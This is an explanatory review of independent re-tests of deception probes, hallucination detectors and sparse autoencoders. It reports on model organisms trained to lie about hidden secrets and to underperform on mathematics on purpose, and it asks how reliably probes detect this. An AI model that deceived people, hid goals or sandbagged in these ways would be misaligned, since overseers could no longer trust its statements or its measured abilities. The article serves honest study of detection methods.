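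The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But when verifying the model organisms, the researchers discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which favoured the judge. The result shows that a judge can catch lies that a model discusses in its reasoning, but it provides little evidence about other lies.

To check whether training a model to lie makes its lies harder to detect, the re-testers gave the prompts for the gender secret to a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie. The activation probe and the follow-up classifier were already at chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so training can't explain their failure here. They seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The new probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop does look like an effect of training, although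 the check covered only one kind of secret and one base model.

The results for the follow-up classifier seem to contradict the original paper, which reported excellent performance on most models trained to lie. But the models in that paper lied in answer to every question after training, while the newer ones lied about a single secret. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the classifier's output closely tracked how likely a model was to lie in its next few answers, which would help it detect models that lie habitually. This may not fully explain the difference, because the classifier also did well in the original paper (an AUROC of 0.98) when a prompt told the model to lie about only one topic.

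### Did the models believe what they denied?

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. It may have come to believe the false statement, or it may produce the words automatically. In either case, a detector that doesn't flag the statement is right, but the researchers will count this as a miss. If the detector flags the statement, it may be responding to a side effect of the training rather than to a lie.

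Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. An observer could find out by checking whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is plainly sceptical. In a similar test of a language model, researchers would vary what the listener seems to believe and check whether the model's statements change in response.

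The labels can also be wrong when a prompt tells the model to lie. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller-style scene in which it described its own rigid posture. MASK would label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real.

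In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, but one sentence telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended a role from the MASK benchmark. They think the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, the claim to be Qwen was honest, although a benchmark could easily count it as a lie.

Cooney and colleagues tried to verify their models' beliefs with tasks that used a secret indirectly. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The model organisms based on the newer Qwen model used the gender they had learned in 78 per cent of such cases, and those based on the older one did so in 60 per cent. An earlier model organism from another team, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed a man 23 per cent of the time. The beliefs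 of Cooney and colleagues' models seem firmer, but these results are only indirect evidence that the models held a belief when they denied it.

Asking a model about itself is also inconclusive. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which many earlier model organisms are based, confessed 17.5 to 20 per cent of the time when the re-testers asked it about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to show. The two Qwen models did so at most 2.5 per cent of the time.

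Some labels are also doubtful because the answer key may be wrong. One set of supposed lies consists of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, given by a model that had answered correctly in harmless contexts. An automated check disagreed with the answer key for 34 per cent of the replies labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. The check also makes mistakes, and the re-testers don't know how much any labelling errors affect published results.

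The tests are also circular in a way that better labelling can't fully fix. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes, and finding that evidence is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore only test detectors on lies that someone has already found a way to expose, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

### What is a probe responding to?

A high score can be hard to interpret. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that separated replies to deceptive prompts from replies to honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. But it did just as well on replies in which the attempt at deception had failed. It had apparently learned to recognise prompts that called for deception, regardless of what the model said in reply.

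*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, 125 are denials of knowledge. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge gets an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations.

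They then compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that used exactly the same sentence. The detectors they had built by having a model play honest and deceptive characters did no better on these than random directions in the activations. A different detector, based on whether the model knows the answer to a question, could separate the lies from the honest replies on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. So some of the relevant information seems to be present, at least in some models.

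### How well do probes transfer to new kinds of lie?

Other results from 2026 support the finding that probes often fail on unfamiliar lies. Natarajan and colleagues applied the original probe recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the Llama model in the original paper, and tested it on ten datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on one set of prompted lies to 0.374 on a part of MASK in which models are pressured to contradict known facts. The original paper reported values above 0.96 on sets such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but the smaller model's probe reached only 0.518 on sandbagging. Some of the difference may come from the model, since detectors tend to do better on more capable ones.

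Most of the variation between probes came from the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions used in training. The best single alternative pair of instructions, which the team chose using a few held-out examples, raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 pairs separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The team chose those pairs using the test data, so 0.797 is probably too high, and they rightly call it a ceiling.

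*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compares probes trained on other material with probes trained on the target data. Training on the target data raised the AUROC from 0.874 to 0.936 and from 0.706 to 0.950 on two insider-trading tests, and from 0.606 to 0.869 on sandbagging. The paper concludes that the activations contain the necessary information but that the transferred probe uses the wrong direction to read it. That is plausible, but a probe trained on the target data can also learn incidental cues in those data, so its high score doesn't prove that it detects lying.

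Results at strict thresholds are worse. Al Zami and colleagues evaluated six detectors on Liars' Bench with thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset. The highest share of lies that any detector caught on any of the four models was 47 per cent. They set the thresholds on the same data they used for the test, so misplaced thresholds can't explain the low detection rates.

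### A more favourable result

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, reported much better results on model organisms from the AI Security Institute. They trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations, mostly ones where the text itself shows whether the last statement is false. Some of the probes combine activations from many tokens and several layers. The team tested the probes on seven model organisms from the institute and one of their own, all based on the newer Qwen model.

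| Model organism | AUROC of the new probe |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight, including the team's own | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Secretly assumes the user is a man | 0.83 |
| Secretly assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 |
| Deliberately fails at mathematics | 0.63 |

The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the better probes in the earlier re-test, but the two figures come from different procedures. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but may also remove difficult cases. They hid the reasoning from the probe.

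They also compared two model organisms that gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, so the wording of the reply can't explain that result. The probe might still be detecting a subject that appeared in one model's training, whether or not the model believes anything about it.

The new probes did not clearly outperform a much simpler method, in which the team asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly better than the probe's. In 2023 Pacchiardi and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless because it never admitted lying, but they looked only at its answers, not their probabilities. The new result is encouraging for lie detection on these models, though not specifically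 for elaborate probes.

The June re-test concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The October results weaken the evidence for that conclusion but do not overturn it. They come from the developers of the new probes and cover only eight model organisms, and a median AUROC near 0.9 still leaves many errors at a strict threshold.

The probe's one clear failure was on the model that deliberately fails at mathematics, and this result also led to a dispute about the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone only asks about it. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues had considered this one of their best-verified designs, because the models reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new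 mathematics questions. Both findings could be correct, since a model might have the goal in mind only while it works on a problem. But if researchers question labels mainly when a detector scores badly, their corrections will tend to raise its measured accuracy.

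## What did re-tests of hallucination detectors find?

A hallucination is a fluent but false answer from a language model. Two re-tests found serious faults in how researchers test hallucination detectors, one in the labels and the other in the test sets. They found these faults even though hallucination detectors should be easier to test than lie detectors. Researchers can usually label false answers with an answer key, but to label lies they need to know what the model believes.

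### How the detectors work

Many detectors assume that a model is less certain when it hallucinates. Perplexity measures this uncertainty from a single answer. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, so it is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half and 10 if it gave every token one tenth. A high value suggests a hallucination, but the model may only have split its probability among several wordings of a correct answer.

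Semantic entropy avoids that problem by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing. The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give 0, however they are worded. Five for Paris and five for Lyon give 0.69, and ten different cities give 2.30. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

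Eigenscore also samples several answers, but it compares the model's internal activations instead of the answers' meanings. It calculates the covariance matrix of the activations and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues to measure how widely the answers are spread. None of these three detectors needs labelled examples.

SAPLMA, a supervised probe from 2023, is a small classifier that reads one layer's activations at the last token of an answer. It must be trained on answers that researchers have labelled true or false.

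### Labels based on word overlap

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers on detectors that need no labelled examples often use ROUGE to decide which answers are false. ROUGE measures word overlap and was designed to grade summaries. The version used here, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. Answers that score below 0.3 count as hallucinations.

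In one example from the paper, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". The model replied with a correct twelve-word sentence that gave the author and the year. The one matching word is all of the reference but only a twelfth of the answer, so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and ROUGE labels the answer false. With a one-word reference and an answer of n words, the score can't exceed 2/(n + 1), so every answer of six words or more fails. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

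The re-testers labelled the same answers again with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared the meaning of each answer with the reference. The answers came from two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three question sets, each with 3,610 to 4,150 questions. On NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches, Mistral answered 39.0 per cent of the questions correctly according to the judge but only 7.8 per cent according to ROUGE.

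The table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open for prompts with no example answers. The first column of scores is for a trivial detector that uses only the answer's length.

| Model and labels | Answer length | Perplexity | Eigenscore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ROUGE | 0.934 | 0.852 | 0.873 | 0.836 |
| Mistral, judge | 0.634 | 0.584 | 0.669 | 0.729 |
| Llama, ROUGE | 0.834 | 0.709 | 0.816 | 0.778 |
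| Llama, judge | 0.616 | 0.700 | 0.686 | 0.742 |

When answers were labeled with ROUGE, counting their words beat all three detectors on both models. ROUGE tends to label long answers false, so any detector that responds to length scores higher by agreeing with ROUGE's mistakes. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

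Janiak and colleagues scored every detector themselves under both sets of labels, so their results show how much the choice of labels affects the scores, but not how inaccurate any particular published figure was.

### The headline figure of 45.9 per cent

The abstract reports drops of up to 45.9 per cent. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral, where its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and it is the drop divided by the lower score. A percentage drop is normally a share of the starting value, as it is in another table in the same paper, which would make this one 31.5 per cent. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

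A worse problem with this example is that the team may have reversed any detector that scored below chance. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, but a dozen are between 0.50 and 0.52. Useless detectors should fall just below 0.5 about as often as just above it. On Mistral, perplexity was lower for longer answers (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE tends to label longer answers false. So the 0.852 probably means that *low* perplexity went with supposedly false answers, the opposite of how the detector is meant to work. If so, someone who used it in the normal way would have done worse than chance, even under the more favorable ROUGE labels.

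The headline figure is also far from typical. The re-test covers six detectors on two models, and three of the twelve averages rose under the judge's labels, all on Llama. The average fall was 0.02 on Llama and 0.12 on Mistral. The fall was also smaller when the prompt included five short example answers. Eigenscore's average on Mistral fell by 0.16 without the examples and by 0.07 with them. Janiak and colleagues think the examples made the answers' format closer to the references', which would make ROUGE less likely to penalise a correct answer for its wording.

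### What happened to the detectors' leads

Replacing the labels lowered most scores but didn't shrink every lead. On NQ-Open, Eigenscore's lead over perplexity grew from 0.021 to 0.085 with Mistral, but fell from 0.107 to −0.014 with Llama, putting perplexity slightly ahead. The Mistral comparison is doubtful if perplexity's ranking of answers was reversed, but the Llama comparison doesn't have that problem.

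Semantic entropy gained most from the better labels. Without example answers in the prompt, it was the best of the six detectors in one of the six combinations of model and question set under ROUGE, and in all six under the judge. Averaged over the three question sets, it trailed Eigenscore by 0.012 on Llama and 0.035 on Mistral under ROUGE, but led by 0.074 on Llama and 0.056 on Mistral under the judge.

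One of the detectors whose scores dropped was the re-testers' own, which they adapted from effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations occupy. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, it scored 0.925 with ROUGE labels but 0.678 with the judge's labels. They report this as a negative result and as an example of how poor labels can mislead people developing a method.

Answer length can match or exceed sophisticated detectors, but it rarely did so against semantic entropy. The team tried three measures: the length of one answer, and the average and standard deviation over several. Even with the best of the three chosen each time, length beat semantic entropy in only one of the 12 combinations of model, question set and prompt under the judge's labels, and tied in another. It often beat the weaker detectors, so it is still a useful baseline.

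The judge's labels also depend on whether refusals count as hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination. When Llama had example answers in its prompt, it refused 924 of the 4,150 questions in one set, and refusals made up more than a quarter of its answers labelled as hallucinations. If a model refuses a question all ten times it is asked, its semantic entropy is zero, so the detector rates the refusal as safe, and these labels count that as a missed hallucination. *CHORD* (2026), which introduces a newer detector, also uses a judge and cites the problems with ROUGE, but it counts refusals as not hallucinated, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

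### The check against human readers

To find out which labels were better, Janiak and colleagues had three volunteers assess each of 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the team, and their assessments agreed well. The following counts are consistent with the published rates.

| | Answers labelled false | Also false according to the volunteers | False answers missed |
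|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 167 | 67 | 3 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 67 | 3 |

ROUGE and the judge missed equally few errors, but ROUGE labelled 100 correct answers false, compared with 24 for the judge. The text of the paper's first version twice wrongly describes ROUGE as raising few false alarms and missing many errors. The version that Janiak and colleagues published in November 2025 corrects only one of these two sentences.

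The sample of 200 answers was not representative, because the team chose it to include a balanced number of cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. At least one of them must be wrong in each of those cases, so ROUGE looks worse than it would on ordinary answers. ROUGE labelled only 97 of the 200 correctly, but if half the sample consisted of disagreements, its accuracy over all of Mistral's NQ-Open answers could be as high as 62 per cent.

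The choice of sample doesn't undermine the comparison. The counts imply that the two methods disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers, and that the judge was right in at least 79 per cent of those disagreements. For this kind of answer, the judge is clearly the better of the two sources of labels.

The judge is still imperfect, since about a quarter of the answers it labelled false were correct. If its errors were unrelated to a detector's scores, they would pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. At the error rates in this sample, a measured 0.584 would correspond to about 0.62 with perfect labels. Such errors can therefore explain only a small part of the fall from 0.852.

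### When the prompt contains the answer

The second re-test, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), looked for faults in the test sets. It evaluated 22 methods on six sets of questions and answers, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, and reported that in four of the sets the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. A detector that reads the model's activations could then pick up differences in wording without learning anything about the model's uncertainty.

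The control was a score based only on how similar two answers are in wording, with more weight on rare words. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark whose false answers were written by ChatGPT. On the other three sets with this fault, its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89.

The control's formula compares an answer with the reference answer, which an ordinary detector doesn't have. So unless the prompt gives away the reference answer, the control doesn't show what a detector could exploit.

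A second experiment, on Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, is more convincing. The probe, DRIFT, reads how activations change from one layer to another. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the usual format but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Some of that drop may instead be because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than ones ChatGPT invented on purpose.

The results also show that a flawed test set can make one detector look much better than another. On HaluEval, DRIFT beat the 2023 probe SAPLMA by 0.96 to 0.54. On HaluBench, where the prompt supposedly doesn't contain the answer, DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, and both averaged 0.879 across 12 models. A paper that introduced DRIFT using HaluEval alone could have reported a huge improvement over a method that did equally well on HaluBench. SAPLMA was also the best of the earlier methods on HaluBench.

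The paper also attributes much of the field's reported progress to faults like this one, but its own table only weakly supports that claim. Of the 14 earlier methods, 13 scored 0.58 or less on HaluEval even with the answer in the prompt. The other, HaMI, scored 0.86, and only Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own methods scored higher. The paper doesn't compare its scores for the earlier methods with the figures in the papers that introduced them, which would be the obvious way to test the claim.

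### Problems with the second re-test

Several statements in the paper conflict with its tables. For example, the text describes the wording control as at chance on HaluBench, but the table lists 0.77. HaluBench may therefore have a milder version of the same fault, and some of SAPLMA's and DRIFT's 0.91 could come from wording.

The paper also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of expert-labelled answers based on retrieved documents, but its table shows scores from 0.39 to 0.78. With 500 answers in these proportions, a useless detector would usually score between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the stated range would mean nearly complete failure. The highest score in the table is much too high to be luck. It belongs to another of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods, which measures how much activations vary between sampled answers. DRIFT's score on MedHallu, a medical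 data set, is 0.55 in the main table, 0.89 in a table of robustness checks and 0.40 in a table about transfer between data sets.

Even the number of methods is inconsistent. The introduction lists six new approaches and 16 baselines, while the methods section lists six and 14. The main table has 22 methods, which matches the introduction's total, but eight of them are new, including two variants of DRIFT.

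The team also wrote its own code for some of the earlier methods, including SAPLMA, HaMI and a detector called MIND, instead of running the original code. A poor result for one of these methods may be due to the new code rather than the method. This is less of a concern for SAPLMA, which scored well on 12 models, because a coding mistake is unlikely to produce that result.

The team also judged its own method more leniently than an earlier one. When its activation-variance method scored 0.27 on one set, the team pointed out that reversing it would give 0.73. It treated the earlier method HalluShift's score of 0.31 on HaluBench as a failure, although reversing that would give 0.69.

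These problems matter most for the paper's broadest negative claim, that detectors trained without labels are near chance when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The claim fits most of the RAGTruth results. But on HaluBench, the label-free methods MIND and HaloScope both scored 0.67, which is well above chance, although below the wording control.

The figures for SelfCheckGPT, which samples ten further answers and checks whether they contradict the original, are harder to interpret. In the tables, it scores 0.54 on HaluBench with the main model and averages 0.56 across 12 models. But in the conclusion, the best probes, at 0.91, are ahead of it by "over 0.12 points". A lead close to 0.12 would put SelfCheckGPT at about 0.79, well above chance, whereas the tables imply a lead of nearly 0.38. The smaller number may be left over from an earlier draft, but readers can't tell which result to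 trust.

### Why the two re-tests disagree about semantic entropy

Semantic entropy was the best detector in the first re-test, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.83 under the judge's labels when the prompt contained no examples. In the second, the two methods based on it scored between 0.49 and 0.67. The main reason is probably that these two methods were probes, which estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer, and the second re-test didn't score semantic entropy itself. Such a probe takes less compute to run, but it can do badly even when semantic entropy is a good signal.

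Hussain and Kantarcioglu may also have sampled answers incorrectly. Janiak and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1, which lets the model's choice of words vary. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe drawing ten varied answers, but their appendix gives a temperature of zero for all text generation. At that setting a model always picks its most probable next token, so the ten answers would be practically identical. The semantic entropy would then be zero for every question, and a probe would have no differences to learn from.

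The same mistake would stop other methods that compare samples from working. It could explain the poor results of SelfCheckGPT and Eigenscore (which the second paper calls INSIDE). Eigenscore scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six sets there, but between 0.64 and 0.73 in the first re-test with the judge's labels. However, the activation-variance method also needs varied samples, and it did well on RAGTruth and HaluBench, so either the appendix is wrong or that method's scores are hard to explain.

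Even with correct sampling, the test sets would have been a problem. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model is about a question, regardless of which answer the detector is given. If a test set pairs every question with one correct answer and one false one, as HaluEval appears to do, both answers get the same score and the AUROC must be 0.5. In the first re-test, each question had one answer, written by the model whose uncertainty the detector measured, which is how semantic entropy is meant to be used. The second re-test is therefore weak evidence against semantic entropy, and the first is better evidence for it, at least for short factual questions and small models.

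### Unfamiliar data and simpler alternatives

Other studies support part of the second re-test's findings on RAGTruth. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that the leading detector's performance on RAGTruth came largely from a spurious correlation in the data. Once they controlled for this, the detector did no better than simple supervised probes, so the correlation had inflated its lead as well as its score. All the methods they analysed performed close to randomly on data unlike the training data.

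DRIFT had the same weakness. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on one data set and tested it on another, its AUROC was usually close to 0.5. The best result was 0.725, when they trained it on HaluEval and tested it on HaluBench, but three of the five probes they trained on other data scored below 0.35 on HaluBench. A supervised probe's high score may therefore apply only to material like its training examples. This also limits the good result for SAPLMA, because the team trained it separately on each data set.

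Detectors built for one kind of text can fail in a similar way. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Critic, a classifier its developers had trained on dialogue. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing gets roughly 0.50 to 0.56. Critic scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three parts of one dialogue benchmark, but 0.49 and 0.53 on two parts of HaluEval, one of which is also dialogue. GPT-4, used as a judge, scored between 0.66 and 0.84 on the same five sets. It was the only method that agreed consistently with the human labels, although Critic beat it on two sets.

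A benchmark paper from July 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, also found that a basic LLM judge was competitive with popular detectors on answers based on retrieved documents. A new detector that beats perplexity or Eigenscore may therefore be of little use to someone who can ask another model to check the answer. The comparison depends on compute as well as accuracy, because a judge requires a second model to read every answer, while a probe can reuse activations the first model has already produced.

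## Do interpretability methods beat simple baselines in independent tests?

A supervised probe can find only what its developers thought to label. Many interpretability researchers have hoped to avoid this limit with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained without labels and are meant to break a model's activations down into separate concepts that people can understand. SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods in comparisons, but some of those results reflect how the tests were designed more than how well SAEs work.

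### What a sparse autoencoder does

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. An activation vector x would then be a weighted sum of concept directions f:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Most of the weights a are zero, because few concepts are relevant at any moment. Nobody knows the true directions, so researchers train an SAE to estimate them.

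An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias to each result and sets most of the results to zero. Each output is a latent, which is active when its value is above zero. The decoder holds one direction for each latent. It approximates x by multiplying each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adding the products. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation while keeping the number of active latents small. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that turned 2,304 activation values into 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time in their main comparison.

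To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and have a language model describe what those texts share. If the description is right, they can detect the concept by reading the latent's value. They can also steer the model being studied towards the concept by adding the latent's direction to the model's activations.

In 2023 two teams reported that SAEs trained on small models had latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. Others soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. SAEs appeal to safety evaluators because an auditor might find a latent for a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

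There was less evidence that SAEs helped with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists three early successes: removing bias from a classifier, finding undesirable features in a model that scores other models' answers, and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each study examined a single example, and some had stronger baselines than others.

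### Classifying text from activations

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they passed these activations through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

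They then simulated someone who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new test data. They measured the AUROC on the test data with and without SAE probes among the options. Choosing the method without using the test data avoids the inflation that comes from reporting the best of several test scores.

When training data were plentiful, an SAE probe scored highest in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on the raw activations did better than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong and when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an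 AUROC of 0.99 in English, but this fell to 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French, because the latent responded to the English words.

The team used the layer on which the baselines did best, which may have favoured the baselines a little. But it also narrowed down the SAEs partly by their average test scores, which would favour the SAEs. Two of the five researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped develop Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs they were testing, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

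Kantamneni and colleagues also re-examined a 2024 report by Bricken and colleagues that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset. Bricken and colleagues had used the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the text, and did the same with each raw activation dimension for the baseline. That method suits a latent, which may stand for one concept, but a single raw dimension usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that learns which tokens to give weight to.

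| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever does better in validation | Last token or weighted tokens, whichever does better in validation | 8.7% |

More than half of the gain that SAE probes made in the second row, by reading every token, disappeared once the baseline could read every token too. The counts are small, though. The paper describes a test on 60 datasets, but the three percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The team also had no access to the original dataset, so the SAE probe may really have won on it.

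### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs can detect and steer 500 concepts. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts that did or did not express each one. For steering, a language model gave each answer three separate grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with a zero on any of them scores zero overall.

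One of the simplest baselines was the difference in means. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The figures in the table are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
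| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing the latent with labelled texts, rather than by its description, closed about 90 per cent of the gap in detection between SAEs and the difference in means. Most of the SAEs' poor result therefore came from descriptions that didn't match what the latents respond to, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were part of the cause. Inaccurate descriptions are a problem for an auditor who relies on them, but the poor result doesn't show that the SAE lacked a suitable latent.

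The detection test was also rather easy. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914, so the generated texts must have contained obvious clues. A harder test might widen the gaps between the leading methods or change their order. Even on these texts, two older interpretability techniques that use gradients to trace a classifier's output back to individual tokens did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.426 and 0.246.

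Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer the model well. The linear probe was close to the best detector but one of the worst at steering, and the better-chosen latents steered no better than the original ones. Asking the model in the prompt to express the concept worked best for steering. Prompting led by much more on the 9-billion-parameter model, where it scored about 1.07, than on the 2-billion-parameter model, where it scored about 0.71 and ReFT-r1 came close on one layer.

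*AxBench* is a fairly neutral comparison of SAEs with prompting, but it also introduces ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that it understated what SAEs can do. They found that SAEs could come close to LoRA on the same benchmark if researchers used labelled data to select and describe the latents. In the original results, LoRA scored slightly higher than ReFT-r1 and nearly four times as high as the SAEs. If the new result holds up, most or all of ReFT-r1's lead over SAEs came from how the SAEs were used. Prompting would still be well ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen developed the selection procedure themselves, so their result needs an independent test too. The procedure also requires labels, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't need them.

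In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said it was giving SAE research a lower priority. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the team's results on a safety-relevant probing task were similar to those of Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. Members of the team had built Gemma Scope, so the report went against their interests, which makes it more credible. But it isn't fully independent support for the earlier findings, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind report and Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 tasks.

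### Comparing trained autoencoders with partly random ones

SAE developers usually support their methods with other measures, such as how well the decoder reconstructs the activations or how accurately a language model can describe the latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores on these measures show that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the directions; one came close to only three of them. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, found 99.9 per cent of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models,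 TopK found 43 per cent and the other three found between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong directions.

In a real model nobody knows the right directions, so the team built three deliberately handicapped SAEs for comparison:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder's directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
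- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random. The SAE learns only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The abstract compares the handicapped SAEs with fully trained ones on the interpretability of latents (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

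These figures come from whichever handicapped SAE did best on each measure. No single handicapped SAE matched the trained SAE on every measure, as these results for one design on Gemma 2 2B show.

| | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
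| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

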